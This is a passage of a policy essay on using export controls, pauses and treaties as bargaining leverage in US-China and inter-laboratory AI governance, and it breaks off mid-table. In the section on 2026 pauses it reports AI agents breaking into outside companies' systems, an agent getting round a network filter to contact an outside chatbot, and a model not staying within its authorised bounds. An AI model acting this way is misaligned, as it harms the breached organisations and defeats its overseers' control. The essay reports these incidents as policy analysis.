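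The Chinese account was more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xi's words are compatible with Bessent's but do not mention the armed forces.

None of this limits a capability. A government could keep a person involved in every military decision, warn its rival about accidents and share its testing methods, and still train any model on as many chips as it could buy. Even the rule on military decisions could become a formality. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless governments define which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure may come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

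The talks may still prove useful. An incident channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway system for an attack, and officials who have compared testing methods would find it easier to negotiate a limit later. But Trump used his visit to Shenzhen to oppose "any form of globalist regulation", so he was not offering such a limit. The United States traded away none of its lead, and Beall could fairly claim that it got roughly the modest agreement he had asked for.

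### A restriction as the bargaining chip

Unlike a missile or an AI model, an export control gives a government leverage without anything being built. The government forbids its own companies to sell something and can offer to lift the ban in return for a concession. If anything outlasts the negotiation, it will therefore be a restriction on sales.

Export controls on chips have different defenders from weapons programmes. A missile contractor wants its programme to continue, but Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, loses sales under the controls and wants fewer of them. The defenders are mostly officials, legislators and analysts who think the controls keep China behind. Chinese chipmakers benefit from the controls, which protect them from their strongest competitor in the Chinese market. Unlike Safeguard, an export control stays in force until somebody removes it.

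In December 2024, shortly before Trump returned to office, an article from the Carnegie Endowment sorted American views on AI exports into three strategies. Supporters of control would keep the best chips and models within a small group of allies. They tend to expect dramatic advances within a few years, which could make even a short lead decisive. Supporters of diffusion would sell American technology widely before Chinese firms can offer an alternative. Many of them expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, and doubt that denying anyone the newest chips matters much. Supporters of leverage would sell the technology in return for concessions.

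The leverage strategy mainly targeted countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had money and energy but needed American chips. Some of its supporters wanted only promises about AI in return, such as better protection for model weights and reports of serious incidents. Others would have asked for almost anything, including military bases, votes at the United Nations and distance from the Chinese company Huawei. In one earlier case, the Emirati company G42 reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment while Washington and Abu Dhabi negotiated over a partnership with Microsoft.

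The strategy shares two weaknesses with missile bargaining. A government can overestimate its leverage and lose the customer to China, or underestimate it and trade away important technology for very little. Export controls, unlike half-built missiles, also tend to lose value over time, and supporters wanted to bargain before Chinese chip production made American chips less valuable.

### Trading restrictions with Beijing

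The Trump administration used the same approach on China. Trump had done something similar in 2018, when he lifted a ban on sales to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE at Xi's request. By June 2025, officials were open about technology controls being part of their trade strategy, according to Transport Topics' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks*. After talks in London that month, Washington agreed to lift some recent controls, including one on chip-design software, in return for easier access to Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics.

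The H20 case is less clear. Nvidia had designed this AI chip to comply with American rules, but in April 2025 the administration restricted its sale to China. In June Bessent told Congress that the London agreement was not a "quid pro quo", and cited the H20 restriction as evidence that the administration was not easing its chip controls. In July the administration reversed the restriction. Bessent then said that it could be called "a negotiating chip" in the trade talks in Geneva and London (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Reuters that "we put that in the trade deal with the magnets" (Malay Mail, 2025).

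China's commerce ministry disagreed. It said Washington had already carried out its side of the London deal by early July and then approved the H20 unprompted (Wang, 2025, *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says*). Each government had a reason for its account. American officials had to defend selling AI chips to a rival, and a concession from Beijing would help them do so. The Chinese ministry would not have wanted to owe anything for the chip.

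Lutnick's own defence of the decision makes it less likely that China conceded much in return. He argued that the H20 was by then only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and comparable to Huawei's best, as Export Compliance Daily reported later that month. If so, the United States gave up little, but Beijing had little reason to offer much for it. The H20 may have been a real bargaining chip, or it may only have been described as one afterwards, which is the mistake Woolf warned about with missiles.

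A later exchange is a clearer example. In late September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended restrictions on listed foreign companies to firms that those companies owned. Six weeks later it suspended the rule for a year, and China suspended its sweeping new controls on rare earths for the same period, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). In November 2026 the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the American suspension to 10 January 2027, when the wider trade truce was also due to end.

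Each government gave up a restriction that was only a few weeks old, so the trade left both roughly where they had been at the start of September 2025. Hayes's 1974 complaint that governments were trading chips for chips fits this case well. Neither side gave up its restriction permanently. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that the rule has not been repealed and that the bureau can bring it back without further notice. There is also no evidence that officials wrote the rule in order to trade it.

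The timing differs sharply from the Cold War cases, in which no programme was traded away early in its development. An export control, unlike an unfinished missile, hurts its target from the day it takes effect, before it has had much time to attract defenders. In the earlier bargaining model, p is already 1 while the political penalty for cancelling is still close to zero.

Export controls are easy to abuse because officials can write one in weeks and offer to withdraw it soon afterwards, whereas a missile takes years and billions of dollars to build. China can do the same with rare earths. Some people who spoke to Transport Topics feared that the London deal had set a dangerous precedent for bigger concessions. China had restricted something the United States needed and received technology in return, so it had good reason to try again.

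Democrats on the House committee that monitors the Chinese Communist Party made a related objection in a July 2025 letter to Lutnick, arguing that using security controls as commercial leverage undermines the controls' purpose and credibility (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025). Allies who have restricted their own exports at Washington's request may wonder why they should bear the cost if the United States might lift its own restrictions in exchange for magnets. The administration could reply that a rare earth shortage is also a security problem, because armed forces need magnets. That would justify trading particular controls after weighing the risks, but Bessent's changing account makes it hard to tell whether anyone weighed them.

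### The H200: loosened without a Chinese concession

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved customers. The United States would receive 25 percent of the revenue, Quartz reported. He had made a similar arrangement for the H20 that August, with a 15 percent share. In both cases the payment that Washington announced came from an American company, not from China.

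The Commerce Department put the new policy into a rule in January 2026. It had previously presumed that it would refuse applications, but would now consider them case by case, under extra security conditions. By 11 May it had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia H200s and similar AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). That was about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. The approved buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military.

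The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, had pushed staff to approve H200 sales faster. But department officials pointed to the new security requirements, and Nvidia said that reviews had taken more than half a year.

Despite the approvals, Nvidia described its shipments as limited and said in November 2026 that it had stopped them. Bessent said that Chinese companies had placed few orders because they were trying to develop their own chips. Whether or not the controls are good for American security, this weakens the H200 as leverage, because China has less reason to make concessions for access to a chip that its companies are trying to replace.

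The United States can reinstate an export control it has suspended, but it cannot recover chips that have reached China. Approving a shipment therefore permanently gives up the leverage of withholding those chips. Washington can still threaten to refuse the next order, but this gives it leverage only if the buyer wants more chips.

### New controls on the eve of a summit

Chinese companies could also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. In November 2026 the administration moved to restrict this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of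 "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. By Nvidia's published figures, that is about 760 H200s.

The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with some exceptions. It can apply to chips already installed in a data centre if the owner later rents them to a covered customer. The United States therefore keeps some power over chips after they are sold, at least in countries where it can enforce the rule.

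The administration released the GPU remote access rule on 15 November, and it took effect on the 19th, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. No official described the rule as a bargaining move, though the timing makes it look like one. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents it as a way to stop companies evading existing controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions public concern about chips reaching China and the prospect of intense scrutiny from Congress, which had become a more immediate problem for the administration. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule, and the presidents did not settle the dispute over chips.

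The bureau announced, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to act. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign of a split within the government. The bureau had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, and had supported a bill to give it that authority. Bessent's Treasury now both writes chip controls and leads the economic talks with China. That would make it easier to trade away the controls in those talks, though it does not show that he plans to.

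| American control | What Washington did | What China gave | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software and other curbs, spring 2025 | Lifted them after the London talks | Easier exports of some rare earths | Traded |
| H20 chip | Restricted sales in April 2025 and reversed this in July | Disputed | Loosened |
| Affiliates Rule | Suspended it after six weeks | Suspended its new rare earth controls | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
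| H200 chip | Began to consider licences in January 2026 | No announced concession | Loosened, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Nvidia's most advanced chips | Refused to sell them to China | Nothing | Kept |
| Remote access to chips | Imposed a new control | Nothing | In force |

The only controls that both governments acknowledge trading were a few weeks old. The United States has tightened and loosened its older limits on advanced chips as its policy changed, but it has kept the strictest ones. Keeping them is not entrenchment as defined here, because officials justified those limits on security grounds when they introduced them in 2022. The traded controls do not show entrenchment either, since the United States withdrew or suspended them once it had a deal.

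The United States has been less satisfied with China's side of the bargain. At the September 2026 summit, nearly a year after the suspension, American officials were still asking for rare earth shipments to return to "appropriate levels". Under a trade of restrictions, both governments can still slow deliveries or refuse licences without formally breaking their word.

Restrictions can also end without a bargain. The November rule formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to much of the world. The bureau had already said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Gulf governments and American chip companies had disliked it, and the United States asked for no general concession in return for dropping it.

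### The case for staying at the frontier

Companies make a different argument for keeping a lead. Anthropic published its version in January 2026, in the constitution for its Claude models. The company argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. It adds that commercial success lets it study frontier models and gives it more influence over policy and industry norms.

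There is some evidence of that influence. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the development of more capable models to stronger safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within eight months. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, now requires the largest developers to publish such a framework. Others were promoting the same idea, so Anthropic can't take all the credit, but a company without a leading model would probably have been taken less seriously.

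On this argument, Anthropic would give up nothing in exchange for better rules, because a laboratory that leaves the frontier loses the influence that justified being there. The company can use its influence on a particular law, but it has to keep training models to have influence over the next one. Every competitor can make the same case, and each new Claude model gives them a reason to develop their own models faster.

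The argument allows for restraint. Anthropic said in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up the race. It released Claude after other companies had narrowed the gap. In its 2026 constitution, Anthropic says it must be willing to give up commercial success whenever its mission requires. Such a commitment from any company would be more credible if the company specified in advance when it would apply.

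The original scaling policy came close to doing so, because Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in a revision effective 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

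There is a reasonable case for the change. If four companies have equally dangerous models and the most careful one stops, the other three carry on and the public is hardly safer. But the new condition limits how long a pause can last. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead, counts anything above one month as significant, and needs five months to improve its safeguards. If its competitors keep working, its lead shrinks to one month after two months. The lead is then no longer significant, so the reason to stay paused is gone with three months of safety work still to do.

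Leads in AI are usually short, so the condition may rarely apply. When two companies are level, each might be willing to pause if the other did, but neither has the lead that would require it to pause first. Anthropic's policy ties slowing down to being ahead. Trump's remarks also linked restraint to the country's lead, but he treated that lead as a reason not to slow down.

### Pledges between the laboratories

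Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whether or not other companies did. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

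This resembles Hayes's preferred alternative to bargaining chips, in which one side publicly takes a modest step and challenges the other to match it. It worked quickly, but the step concerned oversight, not capability. Neither company promised to cancel a model, close a cluster or train more slowly. The part of Amodei's proposal that would limit capability is coordination on pace. That needs competitors to agree, and companies that slow down together might face antitrust trouble. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

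On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with Trump that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and the government cannot enforce it in court. Like the pledges on evaluators, it could make dangerous work easier to notice, but it does not require anyone to stop that work.

### Pauses that were not trades

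Laboratories stopped some work in 2026 for reasons unrelated to bargaining. In July, during a test, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations in badly configured tests. The table compares the decisions that followed.

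| Decision | What stopped | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts | Two weeks for training aimed at deployment. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. |
| Anthropic, August | External cyber tests and some higher-risk training tasks | Several weeks for the training tasks |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until the company is confident that it has additional safeguards |
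| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The release only. The base model reportedly stayed in use for further training. |

OpenAI paused training in September and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons. The pause followed an incident in which an agent got round a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI shelved Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI did not offer to extend the pause if Anthropic or a Chinese laboratory stopped too, and no rival gave anything in return.

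The pauses weaken the claim that a frontier laboratory can never risk stopping. OpenAI halted important work twice in two months while competitors were close behind. But each pause was limited in scope or tied to a problem the company expected to fix, so they are little evidence of what OpenAI would accept in return for a lasting limit.

GPT-6.1 Astra also shows how much can continue after a company withholds a product. Withholding it removed some immediate danger, but OpenAI kept the weights, the cluster and the staff. If the reports are right, it was already using the base model to train something else.

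## Safeguards that keep leverage temporary

A government that trades away a weapon may keep everything it needs to build another unless it has also planned what will happen to the programme and the know-how. OpenAI was in a similar position after it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Some safeguards work before construction begins, when the programme has few defenders. Others work during construction, in the agreement itself or after the agreement is made.

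### Before building

In a published exchange offer, the builder states what it would give up, what it wants in return and by when, which makes a later change of mind embarrassing. NATO's 1979 offer is the best evidence that this safeguard can work, because Washington could hardly refuse its own published terms once Moscow accepted them. The safeguard fails if the builder demands something no rival would concede, as critics said the United States did with the MX missile. Someone other than the programme's sponsors should therefore judge whether the demand is realistic.

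No AI laboratory has made an offer this specific. The closest is an essay Anthropic published in June 2026. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the company as saying "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic accepted that a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides, but proposed none of these. A firmer offer would name a class of future training runs rather than a single model, because any one model soon loses its lead.

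A decision date requires the builder to choose by a set day whether to trade the capability, finish it or cancel it. Without one, a programme can continue for years because nobody has to choose. But officials can postpone the date, so it works better when funding or legal authority expires on the same day.

Another safeguard is to fund research but not production. In the bargaining model described earlier, this keeps the remaining cost high, so the builder will accept less in exchange for giving up the programme. It also limits what the rival will offer, since an unfinished weapon may never work. Funding only research does not guarantee that the programme will end. The B-1 survived cancellation as a set of flying prototypes, and the Strategic Defense Initiative never left the research stage.

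This safeguard is hard to apply to AI because a training run is both research and production. When it ends, the developer has a finished model it can copy. The closest equivalent would let a laboratory prepare data and run small experiments but withhold permission for the large run. Scher and colleagues argue for stopping before the large run because, once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones.

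A builder can also choose leverage that will do little harm if the talks fail and the builder keeps it. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that countries could receive subsidised access to advanced models in exchange for not developing their own. The provider could withdraw access if the other country cheated. But a country that had closed its laboratories would then depend on the provider's goodwill, so the bargain is more plausible for a small ally than for China. Benefits that seem safe can also prove dangerous, as when India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

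Access to chips is harder to withdraw, because a seller can't recall chips it has delivered. One proposed remedy is offline licensing, in which a chip needs a valid licence to operate. A government could then sell chips and let the licences lapse if the buyer broke the agreement. But buyers would have good reason to fear that the seller might also let them lapse over an unrelated dispute.

Verification technology may be the least harmful capability to build as leverage, because if the talks failed, the builder would still have a tool for checking future agreements. Ammann and collaborators have proposed adding a secure processor to AI chips that would block forbidden computations, such as a training run above an agreed size. The processor would check the rules on the chip itself, without reporting the owner's work to anyone, and disable the chip if someone tampered with it. The parties could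 change the rules by an agreed vote.

However, a government puts little pressure on a rival by building something it wants the rival to have. Verification technology helps when both governments want a deal but do not trust each other, and helps much less when one needs to persuade an unwilling rival. The technology is also harmless only if no single country controls its updates. Scher and colleagues thought in November 2025 that sufficiently secure versions were probably two to five years away.

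### While the programme runs

In 1984 Congress tried one of the obvious safeguards on the MX missile, withholding money for 21 missiles until both houses had voted again the following spring. The second vote came just after the Geneva talks had opened, and the administration won it narrowly by arguing that the missile was a bargaining chip. A second vote is a better test if it takes place well before or after a round of talks. Legislators should also have to say whether they would fund the weapon if there were no negotiations.

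A condition on testing worked better for the air force's new anti-satellite missile. From late 1985 Congress barred the air force from testing it against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union refrained from such tests, and the air force gave up the missile in 1988. This was an easier case than the MX because Congress had acted before the weapon entered service and the Soviet Union had already declared its own halt. The know-how survived, and in 2008 the US Navy shot down a failing satellite with a modified missile defence interceptor.

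Independent review is meant to catch cases where a programme's sponsors have changed their reasons for wanting it. The Scowcroft Commission, which gave Reagan a new justification for the MX, shows how such review can fail. To make the review an effective check, a legislature should choose some of the reviewers itself and ask them to compare the new reason with the original one. It should also ask what kind of programme the new reason alone would justify, since a hedge may need a research team but no production line.

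Contracts can make cancellation expensive even when the weapon has little support. American multi-year defence contracts cap the payment the government owes if it cancels early. If this payment is 2 in the earlier model, the midway builder needs a concession worth at least 11 instead of 9. Shorter contracts would avoid this, although contractors charge more when they have less certainty. The legislature could instead require its approval for any contract with a large cancellation payment.

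Most of these controls depend on public money, so they have less effect on a commercial AI laboratory. Governments still provide some things a laboratory needs, such as permits, public land, tax relief and military contracts, and could grant them for a limited period and review the reasons before renewing them. A company's directors could impose similar limits, although investors would probably dislike them. The board could require a new decision before each large training run, or refuse long leases that the company must pay for even if it trains nothing.

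### Would an expiry date tell the rival to wait?

An expiry clause ends a programme on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The main objection is that the rival can wait for the date. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 30 percent chance of renewal and would suffer harm of 12 if the system were finished. It will then offer concessions worth at most 3.6.

A deployment deadline has the opposite default, because the weapon enters service unless there is a deal. If the rival thinks deployment without a deal is 90 percent likely, it will offer up to 10.8. A builder that needs at least 9 can therefore make a deal under the deployment deadline but not under the expiry clause.

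| | Automatic expiry | Deployment deadline |
|---|---|---|
| If nobody acts by the date | The programme ends | The weapon enters service |
| Rival's best offer in the example | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| Main danger | The rival waits | The talks fail and the weapon stays |

The objection is therefore correct for a weapon that will hurt the rival only once it is finished. An expiry clause protects the builder's taxpayers from a permanent programme but somewhat weakens the negotiators' position. A deployment deadline strengthens the negotiators' position but makes a permanent programme more likely. The deadline NATO set in 1979 passed without a deal, and its missiles might have stayed in Europe much longer if the Soviet leadership had not changed.

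Expiry is less of a problem when the leverage is already harming the rival. Suppose a chip restriction expires in a year and the rival loses 1 unit a month until then. It would lose 12 units by waiting, so it is better off giving up 8 in a concession. With only two months left, it would lose just 2 by waiting and would no longer make that concession. A government with such leverage should therefore try to reach a deal early. The suspended Affiliates Rule has the opposite default, since it returns in January 2027 unless Washington extends the suspension.

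Legislators can also make expiry depend on what other countries do. In 1992 Congress passed a law that halted American nuclear tests for nine months, allowed up to 15 more until 30 September 1996, and banned testing after that date unless another country tested. President Clinton extended the halt and never used the 15 tests. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature six days before the deadline.

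This gave other countries little reason to delay their tests until America had stopped, because a test after the deadline would free the United States to resume. But France and China carried out their last tests before the treaty opened for signature, so the advance notice gave them time to finish. Russia had also stopped testing before Congress acted, and the Cold War was over, so the law was not the only reason testing stopped. The treaty has never entered into force, and America still maintains its weapons with computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The United States did not resume testing when India and Pakistan tested in 1998, although the law then allowed it to.

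A conditional expiry may be the best compromise for a government that wants leverage without a permanent programme. The legislature could end funding for production on a set date unless independent intelligence analysts find that the rival has passed a stated limit. The finding is the weak point, because supporters of the programme will want the analysts to conclude that the rival has passed it.

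A particular AI model may lose most of its bargaining value within months, so an expiry date for it would matter only if it came soon. Expiry dates would be more useful for the measures that keep the programme going, such as public subsidies, special permits and exemptions from competition law.

### In the agreement

Verifying removal works best for objects that inspectors can count. Inspectors watched the destruction of the Euromissiles and checked all 97 production facilities declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention. They could also watch a company destroy AI chips, but they could not rule out hidden copies of a model's weights.

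Conversion rules let an owner keep an asset for a different use. The Chemical Weapons Convention allowed 23 of the 97 facilities to become civilian plants, but each had to be no easier to convert back to weapons production than a comparable civilian factory. The Washington Naval Treaty, which let the United States convert battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, was looser. An AI cluster would fail the Chemical Weapons Convention's test because it can easily switch from running models to training them. Conversion rules for AI clusters would therefore need continuous monitoring or hardware restrictions.

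Limits on successors stop a party from replacing what it gave up with a close substitute. The INF Treaty banned new land-based missiles of the kind it eliminated, but it did not cover the similar sea-launched Tomahawk. For AI, a ban on one named model would be nearly useless, because the developer could train another under a new name. A better rule would cover further training of the old model and any new model above a set level of capability or amount of training.

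Compensation can reduce opposition from the people who would lose. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of bomb-grade uranium and sold it to the United States as fuel for power stations. Western countries and Japan also paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research, which gave them less reason to sell what they knew. Scher and colleagues note that the US Constitution would let the government take over private AI chips if it paid for them. A company or country might build more in order to be paid to stop, so compensation should cover only what existed on an earlier date.

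### After the agreement

Nuclear inspectors can monitor for breakout by estimating how quickly a country's uranium and enrichment equipment would yield enough material for a weapon, and scheduling their visits accordingly. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that no similar method exists for AI, because nobody can reliably predict which new capabilities a training run will produce.

Scher and colleagues assume that an H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, can perform about 10^15 useful operations a second under favourable conditions. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days. An inspector who came once a month could miss the whole run, so the cluster would need sensors or resident inspectors.

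Scheduled revision deals with changes that the negotiators did not foresee. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a review conference every five years, though its members have never amended it. An AI agreement would need more frequent reviews, because a fixed compute threshold weakens as training methods improve. If the old threshold stays in force until everyone agrees to lower it, a party that benefits from the delay can block the change. The parties could instead agree in advance that the threshold will fall by a set amount each year unless they vote to keep it.

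### The proposed halt by the United States and China

The most detailed plan for applying these safeguards to AI is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk. Under their plan, the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt for as long as it took to make such systems safe, possibly decades.

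The plan combines limits on training, hardware and research:

- *Training.* Between the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP and the ban at 10^24, a run would need written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Each existing model could receive at most 10^23 FLOP of further training.
- *Chips.* Within 120 days each country would place every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared facility. It would update its register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction.
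- *Research.* The ban on research into better algorithms would extend to work that weakens the monitoring, and member countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach the lower training threshold and two years to reach the upper one. A small unregistered cluster could therefore do modest work without approval, but would be a poor way to break the ban. Somewhat larger clusters would be a harder problem for the plan's inspectors because, according to the plan, those with fewer than 1,000 chips would probably not be easy to locate.

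The treaty would have no expiry date. Its technical director could tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both Washington and Beijing approved it. A review conference would meet every three years. The approval requirement protects each government from overreach by the technical body, but it also lets either government block a lower threshold.

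A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. This is the plan's strictest safeguard against breakout, and probably its least realistic. A government leaves a treaty like this because it wants the capability, and nobody could easily force the United States or China to surrender its chips when it left. The plan allows military strikes as a last resort, but striking a nuclear power would be extraordinarily dangerous.

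Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the chips makes breakout faster. If the world dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their draft keeps the chips so that people can go on using current AI. They also suggest stronger controls, such as switches that would let each superpower shut down the other's clusters, but leave these out of the draft.

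This proposal states that the political will for it does not exist. It suggests starting with joint declarations, secure communication channels and shared information about large training runs. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in 2026 resembles one of these early steps, but it does not commit either country to the later ones.

### Promises between companies

Laboratories might agree to slow down sooner than governments would, but competition law makes this risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn price-fixing and output restrictions without considering the justification. A joint pause in development could look like an output restriction.

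*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) compares four pause schemes that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out in 2023. In each, developers stop work on similar models after one model fails tests for dangerous capabilities.

| Design | How it works | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each laboratory decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
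| Contract | The laboratories promise each other to stop | High; a court might condemn it outright |
| Shared auditor | Each laboratory signs separately with one auditor, which tells them all when to stop | Uncertain, but easier to defend than a contract |
| Legal requirement | The government orders them to stop | None |

Felstead's 2026 article points out that a pause is more likely to hold if the laboratories make firm commitments, notify one another, check compliance and punish anyone who cheats, but that each of these steps would help to prove in court that competitors had made an agreement. Safety may not be an adequate defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

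Other lawyers are less worried. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements to prevent a catastrophe promote competition and increase output. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thought the laboratories had made trouble for themselves by talking about slowing down, when they could have emphasised joint safety protocols and treated any delay as a consequence. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* makes a similar distinction, but a court would still look at what the companies had agreed to do.

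Clubic also mentions a European case in which carmakers paid a fine of about $1 billion. They had cooperated on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The case is a warning against agreeing on a low safety standard, but it is less relevant to agreements to meet a higher one.

American officials have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek one while asking for regulation, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thought they wanted protection from new competitors. Dario Amodei had asked only for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. However, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by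 October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

Much of the official reassurance on antitrust concerns information sharing. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that a 2014 government statement allows competitors to share technical information about cyber threats, but does not settle whether they can coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division has offered to meet laboratories with concerns, and the department can review a proposed arrangement in advance. In February 2026, the department and the FTC also opened an inquiry into new guidance on cooperation between competitors.

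Even favourable guidance would leave some risk, because private plaintiffs and state governments can also sue. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit over alleged coordination between leading AI developers to slow progress. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring every developer to stop at a specified danger level, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. If Congress chose an exemption instead, that should also have an expiry date, or large companies might keep their protection from competition law after the danger that justified it had passed.

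Outside evaluators raise fewer legal problems, because each laboratory can admit them without an agreement with its competitors. Amodei compared them to the supervisors US regulators station inside large banks, and proposed giving them access similar to an employee's. They could then see unreleased models, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in a 2025 exercise. The main weakness is that a laboratory can remove evaluators it admitted voluntarily, though it might be reluctant to if the contract required it to announce and explain the removal.

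| AI safeguard | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Law in California; New York's law takes effect in January 2027 |
| Annual independent audits | Required in Illinois from 2028; federal bills have not become law |
| Evaluators inside laboratories | Anthropic has committed to them, and OpenAI has pledged to match it |
| External auditors under the White House accord | Voluntary |
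| Regular review of a compute threshold | California officials must recommend any changes annually from January 2027 |
| Secure processors that enforce treaty rules on chips | Proposed |
| A binding pause agreed between laboratories | Proposed |
| The US-China halt, including its chip register and research ban | Proposed |

Only the state laws in this table are binding, and none of them requires a laboratory to give up a model or a cluster. Tam notes in *United States* that some of the federal bills would add ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems. Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that on 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI each called for stricter rules and cited their own recent pauses. A company that has already paused once may more readily accept a law that makes its competitors pause too.

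### A hypothetical agreement between two laboratories

Suppose that two American laboratories, Alder and Birch, each have computing power equal to 200,000 H100s. Each plans a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, and neither has a model trained with more than 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Suppose also that Congress has passed a narrow law that lets them agree to defer such runs under government supervision.

| Term | What Alder and Birch agree |
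|---|---|
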